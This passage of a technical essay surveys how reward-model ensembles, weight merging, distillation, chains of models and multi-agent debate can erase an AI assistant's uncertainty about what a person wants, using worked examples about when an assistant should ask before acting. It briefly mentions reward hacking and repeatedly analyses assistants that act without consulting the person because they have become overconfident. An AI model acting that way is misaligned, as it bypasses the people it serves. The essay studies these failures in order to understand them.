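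The earlier analysis of shared errors implies that an agent can act when it should defer if it measures its uncertainty by how much its models disagree. Suppose an agent has five reward models whose predictions of U each have error variance 1, of which 0.9 comes from an error all five share. The variance between their predictions is about 0.1. If their average prediction is 0.4, β is 0.5 and the agent has no other information, it should wait when the variance of its estimate is at least 0.4. An agent that uses 0.1 as that variance will act, but it should wait, because the true variance of the average is 0.9 + 0.1/5, or 0.92.

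Current designs often share even more. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a common approach in which the members are small networks, or *heads*, attached to a single pretrained model. Training keeps each head close to its own random starting point so that the heads remain different. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten heads, each with 2,048 trainable parameters, attached to one frozen model with about two billion parameters. If that model doesn't distinguish between furniture the woman inherited and furniture she bought, none of the heads can represent uncertainty about whether the difference matters to her.

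Disagreement between heads can also be meaningless. Preference data record only which of two answers is better, so adding 10 to all of one head's scores would not change how well it fits the data. The heads would then appear to disagree strongly about everything. *RewardUQ* and Eisenstein and colleagues both add a term to the training objective to prevent this.

Newer experiments confirm the limits of sharing. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines a model that predicts a robot's movements with an ensemble whose members share 89% of their parameters. Replacing the ensemble with five fully separate models improved the ratio of actual error to disagreement by a factor of two, although this figure comes from only four test runs. Disagreement still doesn't measure errors that come from an inadequate model. For reward models, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares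 several measures of uncertainty on three preference datasets. Ensembles were generally better than no measure, but their results varied between datasets. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) defines two parts of the error that better knowledge could remove, one that an ensemble can detect and one that it can't.

### Averaging the weights

Running many reward models takes a lot of computing resources, so developers sometimes merge them into one by averaging their parameters (*weights*). *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) starts several training runs from the same pretrained model, with slightly different settings, and averages the results. The runs need a shared starting point because averaging networks trained separately from scratch usually produces one that doesn't work. An AI judge compared summaries from a language model trained with a merged reward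 model and one trained with the best single reward model, and preferred the first model's summaries 79.4% of the time.

When the weights differ only slightly, the merged model's prediction is close to the average of the separate predictions. *Merge and Guide* (2025) likewise finds that merged models and ensembles earn about the same expected reward when they guide a language model's output. But an agent deciding whether to defer also needs to know how much the predictions disagree. If three models assign clearing the unit a value of 4 and a fourth assigns it −8, an agent that sees all four predictions has a reason to ask. A merged model outputs about 1, the same as the second point estimate in the table above. Ramé and colleagues list this loss of information as a limitation of merging, since an ensemble can use its members' disagreement to estimate uncertainty. They add that if every member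 scores long summaries higher, the merged model probably will too.

They also analyze a simplified two-layer network, in which a member uses a feature of the input only if both layers have learned it. If a share p of the members has learned the feature, it has weight p in the average of their predictions but p² in the merged model, because merging multiplies the feature's strength by p in each layer.

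Suppose five assistants have all learned that the woman likes an empty storage unit, which adds 1 to the value of clearing it. Only the flat assistant has learned that the unit contains her grandmother's furniture, which subtracts 8. Four models predict 1, and the fifth predicts −7. The average prediction is 1 − 8/5 = −0.6, and asking her is worth 0.8. In the simplified network, the merged model predicts 1 − 8/25 = 0.68, so an agent that relies on it clears the unit without asking.

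Ramé and colleagues regard this effect as a benefit, and in their experiments it was. When they reversed a quarter of the training labels, merged models memorised fewer of the wrong labels than ensembles did and judged new kinds of summaries better. All the models had learned from the same data, so a feature that only a few used was likely noise. Ramé and colleagues also suggest merging models trained on different people's private data. In that case, a rare feature may reflect a real preference that only one agent had the chance to observe.

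*UMM-RM* (2025) merges several specialised parts of a reward model to reduce reward hacking. Merging can also give engineers a reason to remove a model's uncertainty beforehand. *DisTaC* (2025) found that three training methods that make image classifiers less confident also made them much less accurate after merging. Adjusting their confidence before the merge restored the accuracy. Whether cautious reward models merge equally badly is an open question.

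### Agents that share a posterior but behave differently

When agents have merged everything they know, they may still behave differently. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that explore the same unknown environment and share all their data immediately. If they all acted on the same best guess, they would all explore the same thing. In *seed sampling*, each agent therefore draws a private random number at the start and keeps it. It combines this number with the shared posterior to obtain one plausible version of the environment, and acts as if that version were true. For a single Gaussian quantity, agent k acts on

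μ + σzₖ

where μ and σ are the shared mean and standard deviation and zₖ is its private number, drawn from a standard bell curve.

One example is a chain of 100 positions with a large reward at one end and an equally large penalty at the other. The agents start near the middle and consider both arrangements equally likely. About half go left and half go right, and each keeps going because its random seed doesn't change. As soon as one reaches an end, they all learn where the reward is, and those still on the way head for it. Agents that drew a new model at every step wandered back and forth and rarely reached an end. In another example, with ten routes, it took 100,000 agents all following the most optimistic estimate to match the average performance of 100 agents using seed sampling. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied the method to balancing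 a pole on a cart, and large groups learned to do it well within 20 seconds.

The variety in their behaviour comes from σ, which shrinks as they share data. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, noise variance 1 and an average observation of 0.4, three agents with private numbers −1, 0 and 1 would act on these values of U:

| Observations shared | σ | Values the three agents act on | Share of a large group that would act |
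|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.2, 0.3, 0.8 | 73% |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.13, 0.38, 0.63 | 93% |
| 99 | 0.1 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | over 99.9% |

After three observations, about a quarter of a large group would not take the action. All the agents have the same belief about what the person wants, and their private numbers alone determine which of them hold back. An observer might mistake this for caution or disagreement. The opposite happened in the information cascade, where agents behaved identically while each was still quite unsure.

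This variety does not make any of the agents defer, either. An agent that treats its sampled value as the truth expects to gain nothing from asking a person, whether the value is 0.8 or −0.2. Under the shared posterior, asking a person who never errs is still worth 0.084 after three observations. To explore this way and still defer when they should, the agents would have to use the shared posterior to decide whether to ask, and their private samples only to choose among actions that need no approval.

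## Distilling one model from another

Developers can merge models only if their parameters are compatible. To copy what one model has learned into another of a different size or design, they use distillation, which means recording a teacher model's outputs and training a student model to reproduce them. The student is usually smaller and takes less compute to run. How much of the teacher's uncertainty the student learns depends on which outputs developers record.

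Suppose the teacher is the money assistant, which believes with 75% probability that the woman wants her stored furniture gone. Its developers could record one sampled answer, "gone" or "keep", or they could record the full probabilities, 75% and 25%. If the teacher is an ensemble, they could also record each member's probabilities.

A student can learn the teacher's uncertainty from sampled answers if there are enough of them. If it is trained on a thousand similar questions and the answer to three quarters of them is "gone", it can learn to answer "gone" with probability 75%. If it is trained on the question only once and memorises the answer, it becomes certain of whichever answer the teacher happened to give. If the developers always record the teacher's most likely answer, the student is trained only on "gone", however many questions they include.

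### Training on single answers

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, measured both how unsure each student is and how much students trained in the same way differ from each other. They began with linear regression, where they could calculate the answer exactly. The teacher's prediction for an input x is a linear function of x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ_T², and the student fits a line to these predictions by least squares. If X is the matrix of training inputs, the variance across students of their predictions at x is

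σ_T² xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Doubling the variance of the teacher's noise therefore doubles the variance between students. But each student makes a single prediction for each input, with no noise, so the teacher's randomness appears only as differences between students.

In an experiment with Boston house prices, Cui and Pei trained 1,000 students at each of several noise levels. The variance between students grew roughly in proportion to the noise for linear models, as the theorem predicts, and faster than that for small neural networks. The students' accuracy fell in both cases.

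Cui and Pei then used the language model GPT-2 to teach ten copies of a smaller model, DistilGPT2, to answer biomedical questions, with one sampled answer per question. Each student's answers varied less than the teacher's. A short proof gives conditions under which the students are, on average, no more unsure than the teacher. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is concave, so the students' average entropy is at most the entropy of their averaged distribution. The proof then assumes that the entropy of this averaged distribution is no higher than the teacher's. They checked this assumption using the variety in the meaning of sampled answers as a rough substitute for entropy, and it held for at least 99.96% of questions.

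The effect can be extreme in the storage unit example. If many students each memorise one sampled answer, about three quarters are certain that the woman wants the furniture gone, and the rest are certain that she wants to keep it. The students' average probability that she wants it gone is still 75%. But asking her, which was worth 2 to the teacher, is worth nothing to any student.

The language-model students also differed for reasons unrelated to sampling. When Cui and Pei made small random changes to the students' starting parameters and trained them all on the same answers, the students became less like the teacher and less like each other.

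Narrowing does not always happen. When 20 students started from identical parameters and learned from the same fixed set of answers, their own answers varied very slightly more than the teacher's. In tests with simple classifiers, where the students learned from the teacher's most likely label, Cui and Pei found no significant loss of entropy on any of five datasets. But their criterion was too lenient, because they looked for overlap between the ranges of entropy over individual test examples, and these can overlap even when the averages differ. In a task of predicting forest types, a logistic regression's average entropy over 10,000 test examples fell from 0.80 to 0.41. On small images of handwritten digits, it barely changed.

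### Two corrections and their effect

Cui and Pei propose two remedies. One is to sample k answers from the teacher for each question and train on their average, which divides the variance of the noise by k. The other, *variance-weighting*, combines the teacher's average with the student's own estimate and gives more weight to whichever varies less:

w_T = (1/σ_T²) / (1/σ_T² + 1/σ_S²)

Here w_T is the teacher's weight, and σ_S² is the variance of the student's answers. In the regression and neural-network experiments, both remedies reduced the variance between students. The language models gave these results:

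| Training answers per question | Similarity to the correct answer | Noise added by distillation | Match with the teacher's variability (R²) | Variance between students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.319 | 0.173 | 0.071 | 0.015 |
| Five, used separately | 0.353 | 0.152 | 0.138 | 0.017 |
| Five, averaged | 0.365 | 0.136 | 0.144 | 0.017 |
| Five, variance-weighted | 0.365 | 0.139 | 0.152 | 0.017 |

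The students' answers improved, and their variability came closer to the teacher's. The students did not become more alike, although Cui and Pei describe them as more stable. A student trained on experts' answers, without a teacher, had an R² of 0.151. So on this measure, the best correction only made up for what training on single answers had lost.

Neither remedy is designed to preserve a reason to defer. Suppose the money assistant's sampled estimates of the value of clearing the unit are 4 three-quarters of the time and −8 otherwise. A student that learns from averages of many such estimates learns the value 1, the same point estimate that removed the reason to ask in the earlier example of sharing a model. Variance-weighting adds the precisions of the student's and teacher's estimates as if the two were independent. But the student learned from the teacher, so an agent that took the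 resulting variance as its own uncertainty would count some evidence twice.

### Two ensembles with the same average

Full probabilities avoid the noise of sampling, but they can still hide what kind of doubt the teacher has. Suppose the flat assistant can buy the woman a ticket to an open-air concert, which is worth 3 to her if she enjoys the evening and −2 if she doesn't. She has to decide before anyone knows whether it will rain. Two ensembles, each with two models, predict whether she will enjoy it:

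| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Value of asking her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Ensemble B | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 |

In ensemble A, both models predict that a person will enjoy a concert if it stays dry, and the chance of rain is 50%. She can't predict the weather, so asking her wouldn't help. In ensemble B, the weather doesn't matter, but one model predicts that she loves the band and the other that she hates it. She knows which is right, and her answer would prevent a loss of 2 half the time. A student model trained on the average of either ensemble's predictions learns only that she has a 50% chance of enjoying the concert, which isn't enough to determine whether to ask her.

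Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, use a standard formula to separate the two kinds of doubt:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The average entropy of the members measures the randomness that would remain if one knew which member was right. Disagreement measures how much one would learn about the outcome by finding out which member is right. Ensembles A and B both have a total entropy of 1 bit, but all of it is randomness in A and disagreement in B.

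This division doesn't quite match what an agent needs to know before it defers. Every model may treat whether the woman feels like going out tonight as random, but she knows the answer. An agent can therefore have good reason to ask her even when its models agree perfectly.

### Keeping the ensemble's separate predictions

In 2019, Andrey Malinin, Bruno Mlodozeniec and Mark Gales proposed *ensemble distribution distillation*, in which the student learns both the average of the members' predictions and how those predictions are distributed. The student usually represents this with a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over sets of probabilities. It produces a positive number α_c for each possible answer c. Its average probability for c is α_c/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of these numbers, and a larger α₀ indicates closer agreement among the members. For ensemble A, a student could output 50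 and 50. Outputs of 1 and 1 have the same average but make every probability from 0% to 100% equally plausible.

Nemani and colleagues call their version *evidential distillation*. They used the language model Mistral 7B to classify texts, and made ensembles from it by varying either the prompt or the fine-tuned parameters. They trained Dirichlet students on the members' separate predictions. A student processes each text only once, so it was 11 to 36 times faster than the ensemble of prompts, with similar accuracy.

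They also tested whether students trained on Amazon reviews could recognise unfamiliar kinds of text by the models' disagreement. The student of the prompt ensemble did this at least as well as its teacher on all three other datasets, but it often reported less disagreement. On average, disagreement fell from 0.08 to 0.03 for YouTube comments and from 0.13 to 0.08 for Yahoo Answers questions, while the randomness it reported rose from 0.17 to 0.57 and from 0.40 to 2.07, respectively. An agent that asked a person whenever disagreement passed a fixed threshold would therefore ask less often after distillation, even though its total uncertainty had increased.

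The design also limits how much disagreement the student can represent. In Nemani and colleagues' formula, every α_c is greater than 1, so a student of ensemble B can at most approach a uniform distribution over probabilities. Asking the woman about the concert would be worth less than 0.4 under the student's distribution, compared with 1 under the ensemble's.

### Making students more confident than their teachers

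Other researchers treat a teacher's uncertainty as something to filter out. *Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) proposes a method called CaRE-KD on the grounds that uncertain teachers are poor teachers. In one pair of models, training improved the student by a median of 4% where the teacher was confident, but only 0.5% where it was unsure.

The first approach changes the training objective from word to word. When the teacher is more confident than the student, the objective penalises the student for giving too little probability to any word the teacher gives some probability. When the student is more confident, the objective lets it concentrate on some of the teacher's options and ignore the rest. In the version that shifts gradually between these two objectives, training can also raise the student's confidence when the teacher is comparatively unsure.

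The other approach is to skip some training batches. Sengupta and colleagues run each model several times with random parts of the network switched off and measure how much its predictions vary. If this variation is unusually high for the teacher and unusually low for the student, they don't train the student on that batch.

On one set of instructions, the average disagreement score was 0.52 for the teacher and 0.077 for the student. CaRE-KD also improved results on tasks with answers that are easy to check. A student trained with it solved 73.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 72.2% for the best competing method, and 62.4% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 60.3%. Students trained with CaRE-KD usually followed instructions better than those trained with other methods.

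These gains don't show that the teacher was wrong wherever the method ignored it. An AI judge gave the teacher's answers an average factuality score of 25.2 where the rule rejected them and 28.6 elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ignoring the teacher is riskier when its doubt concerns a person's wishes. A student may be confident that the woman wants an empty storage unit only because it doesn't know that the unit contains her grandmother's furniture. If the teacher knows this and is unsure, the rule could discard the doubt that would have led the student to ask her.

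### Imitating an assistant that is unsure

A student can also learn from a teacher that handles uncertainty correctly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and there are 624 possible sets of preferences.

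Because this number is small, Qiu and colleagues could build a Bayesian assistant that updates the probability of each set exactly. It starts with all of them equally likely and recommends the flight that looks best under its current belief. They trained language models on its recommendations, and trained other copies on those of a teacher that always knows what the user wants. This table gives the percentage of correct recommendations on new flights after five rounds:

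| Model | Before training | Teacher that knows the answer | Bayesian teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |

The Bayesian assistant reached 81% accuracy, compared with 33% for random choice. Its students did better than the other teacher's students, even though it often recommended the wrong flight in early rounds. This is probably because its recommendations depend only on evidence the student can also see. The other teacher's early recommendations depend on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet, so they look partly random to the student.

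The advantage carried over to tasks the students had not trained on. Gemma recommended the right hotel 66% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 53% after learning from the teacher that knew the answer. For online shopping, the figures were 73% and 61%. Bayesian teaching also did better with real people, though every model was less accurate with them because their choices didn't always match their stated preferences.

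A student can make better recommendations and still have the wrong amount of doubt. The Bayesian assistant recommends only one flight at a time, so a student that imitated it perfectly would give that flight a probability of 100%, even when the assistant had assigned two flights similar probabilities. In principle, the teacher that is given the answer would do better. Among users who have made the same choices so far, it recommends each flight exactly as often as the Bayesian assistant's belief implies, so a student with unlimited data would learn the correct probabilities.

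This did not happen with the amount of data Qiu and colleagues used. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the same models more closely and shows that the Bayesian-taught Gemma better reflected when the assistant was unsure. Its entropy had a correlation of 0.61 with the assistant's, compared with 0.30 for the other student. But both students were more decisive than the assistant.

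Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read estimates of beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both students, more accurately in the Bayesian-taught one. When they inserted a different belief there, the Bayesian-taught student's recommendations tended to change as Bayes' rule would require, with a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 52% for the other student, which is close to chance. Some of the teacher's uncertainty can therefore survive inside a student whose answers look too sure, and a designer might be able to use it to decide when the student should ask.

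Unlike these students, the ones trained in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) could ask the user questions. Their Bayesian teacher asks a simulated user to compare pairs of films, choosing the question with the highest expected information gain each time. After ten questions, it recommends one of 40 films the user hasn't seen. A student trained only on the teacher's questions and recommendations found the user's best film 8.5% of the time. A student also trained to write down the teacher's belief before each step found it 34.5% of the time, compared with 41% for the teacher.

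The first student had asked fairly good questions but couldn't make good use of the answers. When Li and colleagues applied a Bayesian calculation to those answers, they recovered much of the teacher's success. An assistant distilled from a deferential teacher might similarly keep asking the woman for permission in familiar situations, but lack the uncertainty it needs to recognize when a new situation calls for a question.

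Writing down the belief helped, but in the film task the student recorded only its average estimate of each preference, not how sure it was, so errors could go unnoticed. In a word-guessing game, the student wrongly crossed the correct word off its list in about 2% of games, then repeated the same guess until it ran out of attempts. Unlike Qiu and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that the skill did not transfer to tasks outside the training data.

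### When students teach other students

Small losses of uncertainty can add up when each student becomes the next one's teacher. Suppose the value to the woman of accepting an invitation varies with her mood and has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. She knows her mood on the day, so asking her is useful even if an assistant knows this distribution exactly. The first assistant has the correct distribution and generates m simulated examples from it. A second assistant fits a Gaussian to those examples and generates m new ones for a third, and so on.

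Each student sets its mean to the average of its examples and its variance to their average squared distance from that mean. The average of a sample lies closer to the sample, on the whole, than the true mean does, so the fitted variance is on average too small by a factor of 1 − 1/m. After t generations, the expected variance is

(1 − 1/m)^t

With m = 20, about 21% is left after 30 generations, averaged over many chains. A few unusually wide chains raise that average, and half of all chains have less than about 4% left. If each student corrects for the bias by dividing by m − 1 instead of m, the average stays at 100%, but half of the chains still fall below about 20%. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues popularised the term *model collapse* for this kind of loss.

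The means drift at the same time, because each sample's average differs a little from its teacher's mean. With m = 20, many separate chains would develop like this:

| Generation | Average variance within a student | Variance of the mean across chains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The two columns always add up to 1. As students become less uncertain, disagreement between students from different chains grows by the same amount, as in Cui and Pei's regression. An observer who saw only one chain would see increasingly confident assistants and no sign of disagreement.

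If the woman's errors correspond to β = 0.5, an assistant waits for her when the absolute value of its mean is at most its variance. If the true mean is 0.4, the first assistant waits. If the mean stayed at 0.4 and the variance followed the average in the table, the eighteenth generation would be the first to accept invitations without asking, even though her moods are just as changeable.

### Students with a prior

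These students have no prior, so they treat the spread of a small sample as the true spread. In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish studied how languages change as each generation learns from the last, using chains of Bayesian learners that all have the same prior. Each learner sees data from its predecessor, calculates a posterior, chooses a hypothesis and produces data for its successor.

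Griffiths and Kalish proved that when each learner in a chain learns from the one before, the outcome depends on how the learners choose a hypothesis. If each samples from its posterior, then after many generations the probability of each hypothesis equals its prior probability, under mild conditions. If each picks the most probable hypothesis, the outcome also depends on how informative the data are, and the chain can greatly exaggerate a preference in the prior.

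Suppose a chain of assistants starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the woman wants her furniture gone, and each passes its successor one hint. The long-run share of assistants that choose "gone" is then:

| How much likelier a hint is to be right than wrong | Assistants that sample | Assistants that pick the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 75% | 50% |
| 2 times | 75% | 100% |

A hint that is six times as likely to be right as wrong outweighs the prior, so assistants that pick the most likely answer copy it. Since errors are equally common in both directions, half of the assistants give each answer. The weaker hint never outweighs the prior, so assistants that receive it all choose "gone".

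Sampling preserves the original doubt by losing the evidence. If the woman wants to keep her furniture and the first assistant knows it, the fifth assistant after it chooses "keep" with a probability of only 26%, almost the same as the prior. The later assistants are also overconfident, because each treats its predecessor's hint as direct evidence about her. With the stronger hints, they value asking a person who never errs at 0.7 on average, but asking is really worth 2 late in the chain, because the hints there carry almost no information about her wishes.

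### What fresh human data changes

New observations of the woman can stop both kinds of drift. In the chain that learns about her moods, if two of every 20 examples are her real reactions to invitations and the other 18 come from the previous assistant, the average variance settles at 0.79 instead of falling to zero. With one real reaction in 20, it settles at 0.66. Reusing her original reactions in every generation would also keep the chain from drifting, but an assistant that counted them as new evidence each time would become too sure of her average mood.

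Suppose each assistant in the chain that learns about the furniture receives one hint from its predecessor and one from the woman herself, and each hint is six times as likely to be right as wrong. If she wants to keep the furniture, the long-run share of assistants that choose "keep" rises from 25% to 54%.

Human data can also show how much is still unknown. Cui and Pei prove that if a linear teacher labels the data without noise, every student recovers the teacher's line exactly, whichever examples it trains on, so the students agree even if the teacher learned from too little data and is badly wrong. When students instead train on different samples of m human answers, their predictions differ, with a variance that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m. A developer can use these differences to estimate how much the data leave open, apart from any error that all the answers share.

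New data do not always make an assistant less certain. Her reactions to invitations show that her moods really vary, so an assistant still has reason to ask her each time. But if each assistant kept a full record of her hints about the furniture, it would eventually learn what she wants.

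## What happens when language-model agents talk to each other

The theory so far concerns an agent's value uncertainty. Experiments on conversations between language models use cruder measures: the confidence agents state, how much an agent's answers vary when asked the same question several times, and how much answers differ between agents.

Stated confidence is a number that a model writes next to its answer. Researchers can check how well calibrated that number is, but a model's statements about itself can be a poor guide to its behaviour. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents made risky decisions in pairs, and their statements about responsibility bore little relation to how far they had given way to their partners.

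If the money assistant says "gone" in seven of ten attempts at the same question, it is not necessarily 70% confident. An assistant that always gives its best guess would say "gone" all ten times whether it was 51% or 99% sure. The spread of answers across agents is also an unreliable measure of uncertainty, because agents can agree while each is unsure, as in information cascades, or behave differently while holding the same belief, as in seed sampling.

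Even a perfect measure of confidence would not capture how bad a mistake would be or whether the person knows better, and both matter for deference. Most of the experiments also use exam questions or political topics, where no particular person's wishes are at stake, so they are only indirect evidence about deference.

### A discussion between 25 agents

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured how discussion changes the spread of positions across agents. They had 25 agents discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration, or whether politics should move to the left. Each agent played a role, such as nurse or shop owner, and started with an assigned position between −1 (strongly against) and 1 (strongly for). Twelve agents started on each side and one started neutral. In each of ten rounds, every agent wrote a short statement of its view. From the second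 round on, each agent could read its own previous statement and those of its neighbours. A separate model then scored the position in each statement.

All the agents in a run used the same small open model, either Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 7B. Fadel and colleagues connected them in three ways. In the first network, every agent read all the others. In the second, the agents were arranged in a ring and read mostly their nearest neighbours. In the third, they formed two blocks with few links between them. For comparison, the same agents also went through ten rounds alone, reading only their own earlier statements. The first round was identical in all four conditions, with an average variance of 0.573 between positions.

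| Condition | Neighbours per agent | Variance after ten rounds | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0.324 | 44% |
| Ring with shortcuts | 6 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two blocks | 6 to 7 | 0.097 | 82% |
| Everyone connected | 24 | 0.075 | 86% |

In 98 of 108 runs, the group ended less varied than the same agents did alone. But the agents also lost a lot of variety without contact, nearly all of it between the first and second rounds. They may have drifted towards the model's own opinions. The prompts may also have contributed, since only the first one told agents to match the strength of their wording to their position. Without the solo runs, all of this loss would have looked like an effect of discussion.

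In 53 group runs, every agent that still held a position was on the same side, and in 21 of these all 25 agents held the same extreme position. Another 36 runs came close to this, nine stayed diverse, and the remaining ten were at least as varied as the solo runs. DeGroot averaging would have brought the groups close to neutral, because their starting positions were balanced. The average distance from neutral started at 0.70, rose to 0.78 in groups and fell to 0.60 in agents that worked alone.

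The ring kept more variety than the fully connected network, but it also had far fewer links, so the experiment can't show whether its shape mattered. Chance also had a large effect. All three repetitions ended in the same kind of outcome in only eight of 36 combinations of model, topic and network.

Suppose a developer has a group of assistants consult a person whenever the variance of the assistants' positions is above 0.25. Going by these averages, they would consult her at the start and after ten rounds without discussion. They would not consult her after ten rounds of discussion in any of the networks, even though the discussion would have taught them nothing new about her.

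### Three attempted remedies

Fadel and colleagues tested three changes to the prompts and the procedure:

- *Private Anchor* has each agent write a private reply as well as a public one, and tells it to lean on its own view.
- *Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate* removes names and repeated arguments, and brings back arguments for a side that has nearly vanished. Each agent answers twice, with the two sides' arguments in opposite orders, and changes its position only if both answers move the same way. Agents that haven't moved for two rounds must respond to a devil's advocate.
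- *Role-Grounding Reasoning* has each agent write an observation from its own role and reason from that.

| Remedy | Variance after ten rounds | Runs with more variance than without it | Runs that lost half their variance | Average round when they had lost half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | – | 105 of 108 | 2.84 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 0.179 | 65 of 108 | 89 of 108 | 3.88 |
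| Private Anchor, private replies | 0.169 | 68 of 108 | 104 of 108 | 2.85 |
| Order-Balanced Debate | 0.226 | 84 of 108 | 91 of 108 | 3.95 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 74 of 108 | 84 of 108 | 3.64 |

Most of the remedies delayed the loss by about a round. The private replies lost half their variance as early as replies with no remedy did, so the agents weren't just hiding their real views from the group. Order-balanced debate did best, with only five runs counted as one-sided. But its rule for accepting changes makes agents less likely to change their views whatever they hear, so they may have resisted arguments without staying uncertain.

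These results come from models much smaller than those behind current assistants. Fadel and colleagues checked the scoring model against one person's labels for 1,473 statements. The model gave the same label for 62% of them and was within one point on the seven-point scale for 93%. It also helped run two of the remedies, so the results for those remedies are not independent of the scoring model.

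A bigger limitation for deference is that the agents were playing roles rather than holding positions they had learned from evidence, so an agent that drops its role has not become more certain about what a person wants. Losing the role would still matter if each agent were supposed to represent someone. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) raises this concern about agents that represent different groups in healthcare planning, and separately measures whether they agree and whether they keep their own priorities.

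### Confidence that rises whether or not the answer is right

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied agents' stated confidence in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The agents answered questions about finance, medicine, ethics and general knowledge, solved programming problems, and worked out answers that required several facts. The researchers used seven open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS 120B, mostly in teams of three, five or seven agents. Each agent first answered alone. In each of up to four further rounds, it saw the others' answers, explanations and confidence before answering again.

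Between the first round and the last, average confidence rose by 10.49 points to 89.34 in discussions that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.54 points to 93.10 in those that ended with the right one. The starting averages were therefore about 79 and 88.

Confidence therefore had more room to rise in the discussions that ended in a wrong answer. It rose by about half the distance to 100 in those discussions, and by about 45% of the distance in those that ended in a right answer. Because these proportions were nearly the same, discussion made confidence a worse guide to which answers were wrong. An assistant that consulted a person whenever its confidence was below 85 would, on average, have done so at the start of the discussions that ended in a wrong answer, but not at the end.

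Agents that changed their answers became more confident, by 10.56 points when the discussion ended on the right answer and 7.42 when it ended on a wrong one. Larger teams more often overruled a minority that had been right at the start, in 11% of discussions among three agents and 18% among seven.

In 46% of discussions, at least one agent answered "unknown", and about half of these answers changed to a definite one in the next round. Pitre and colleagues call this recovery, which makes sense for an exam question. But an assistant that should ask when it is unsure may do better to keep "unknown" as its answer. Many of the "unknown" answers were blank replies, however, so they are a poor measure of doubt.

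Some increase in confidence is reasonable when others agree, but agents that have read each other's arguments are not independent sources. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, measured how much this matters. They had 30 pairs of open models debate for one round, then added the two agents' log-odds, which is the correct rule for independent evidence if both answers start out equally likely. The results were overconfident. They therefore multiplied the sum by a discount, fitted to separate data:

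log-odds of the shared answer = w(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the agents' own log-odds. The fitted w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. If two agents are each 80% sure of the same answer, adding their log-odds gives 94%, and the discounted sum gives 86%. By this measure, two agents are worth about 1.3 independent ones. In the main method, the discount reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.100 to 0.055 when the confidence came from the models' word probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models stated it themselves.

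Like the earlier checks for shared mistakes, this correction needs questions with known answers.

### Training agents to use confidence

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of debate in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. The probability that an agent gives a particular answer next is that answer's share of its total count. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching count for every answer it heard. Choi and colleagues had already proved that in this model, if the agents all start with the same belief and all hear each other, the expected probability of the right answer never changes.

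But the counts still grow. With five agents, each adds five counts per round, which is another form of double counting. The agents therefore shift less with each round, and they settle on an answer that is on average no better than their first.

Zhu and colleagues weight each count by the confidence of the agent that gave the answer. If confident answers are right more often than unconfident ones, the expected probability of the right answer then rises. They trained two small models to meet this condition. The agents stated a confidence from 0 to 10, and the training reward for it was proportional to

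z log(w) + (1 − z) log(1 − w)

where w is the confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. It also earned a reward for right answers after seeing the others' answers and confidence, so it could learn when to trust them.

Without this training, five rounds of debate did worse than a simple majority vote on 11 of 16 combinations of model and test, but with it, debate did better on 15. Some gains were tiny, but the Llama model improved from 29.0% to 35.2% on a set of difficult science questions. These figures measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the agents' confidence had become realistic.

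Agents trained this way and untrained agents both become harder to persuade as they talk, but the trained agents would have a better reason to stop deferring because they are more likely to have settled on the truth. As with Elahi and colleagues' discount, the training requires someone who knows the right answers.

### What gets lost in a message

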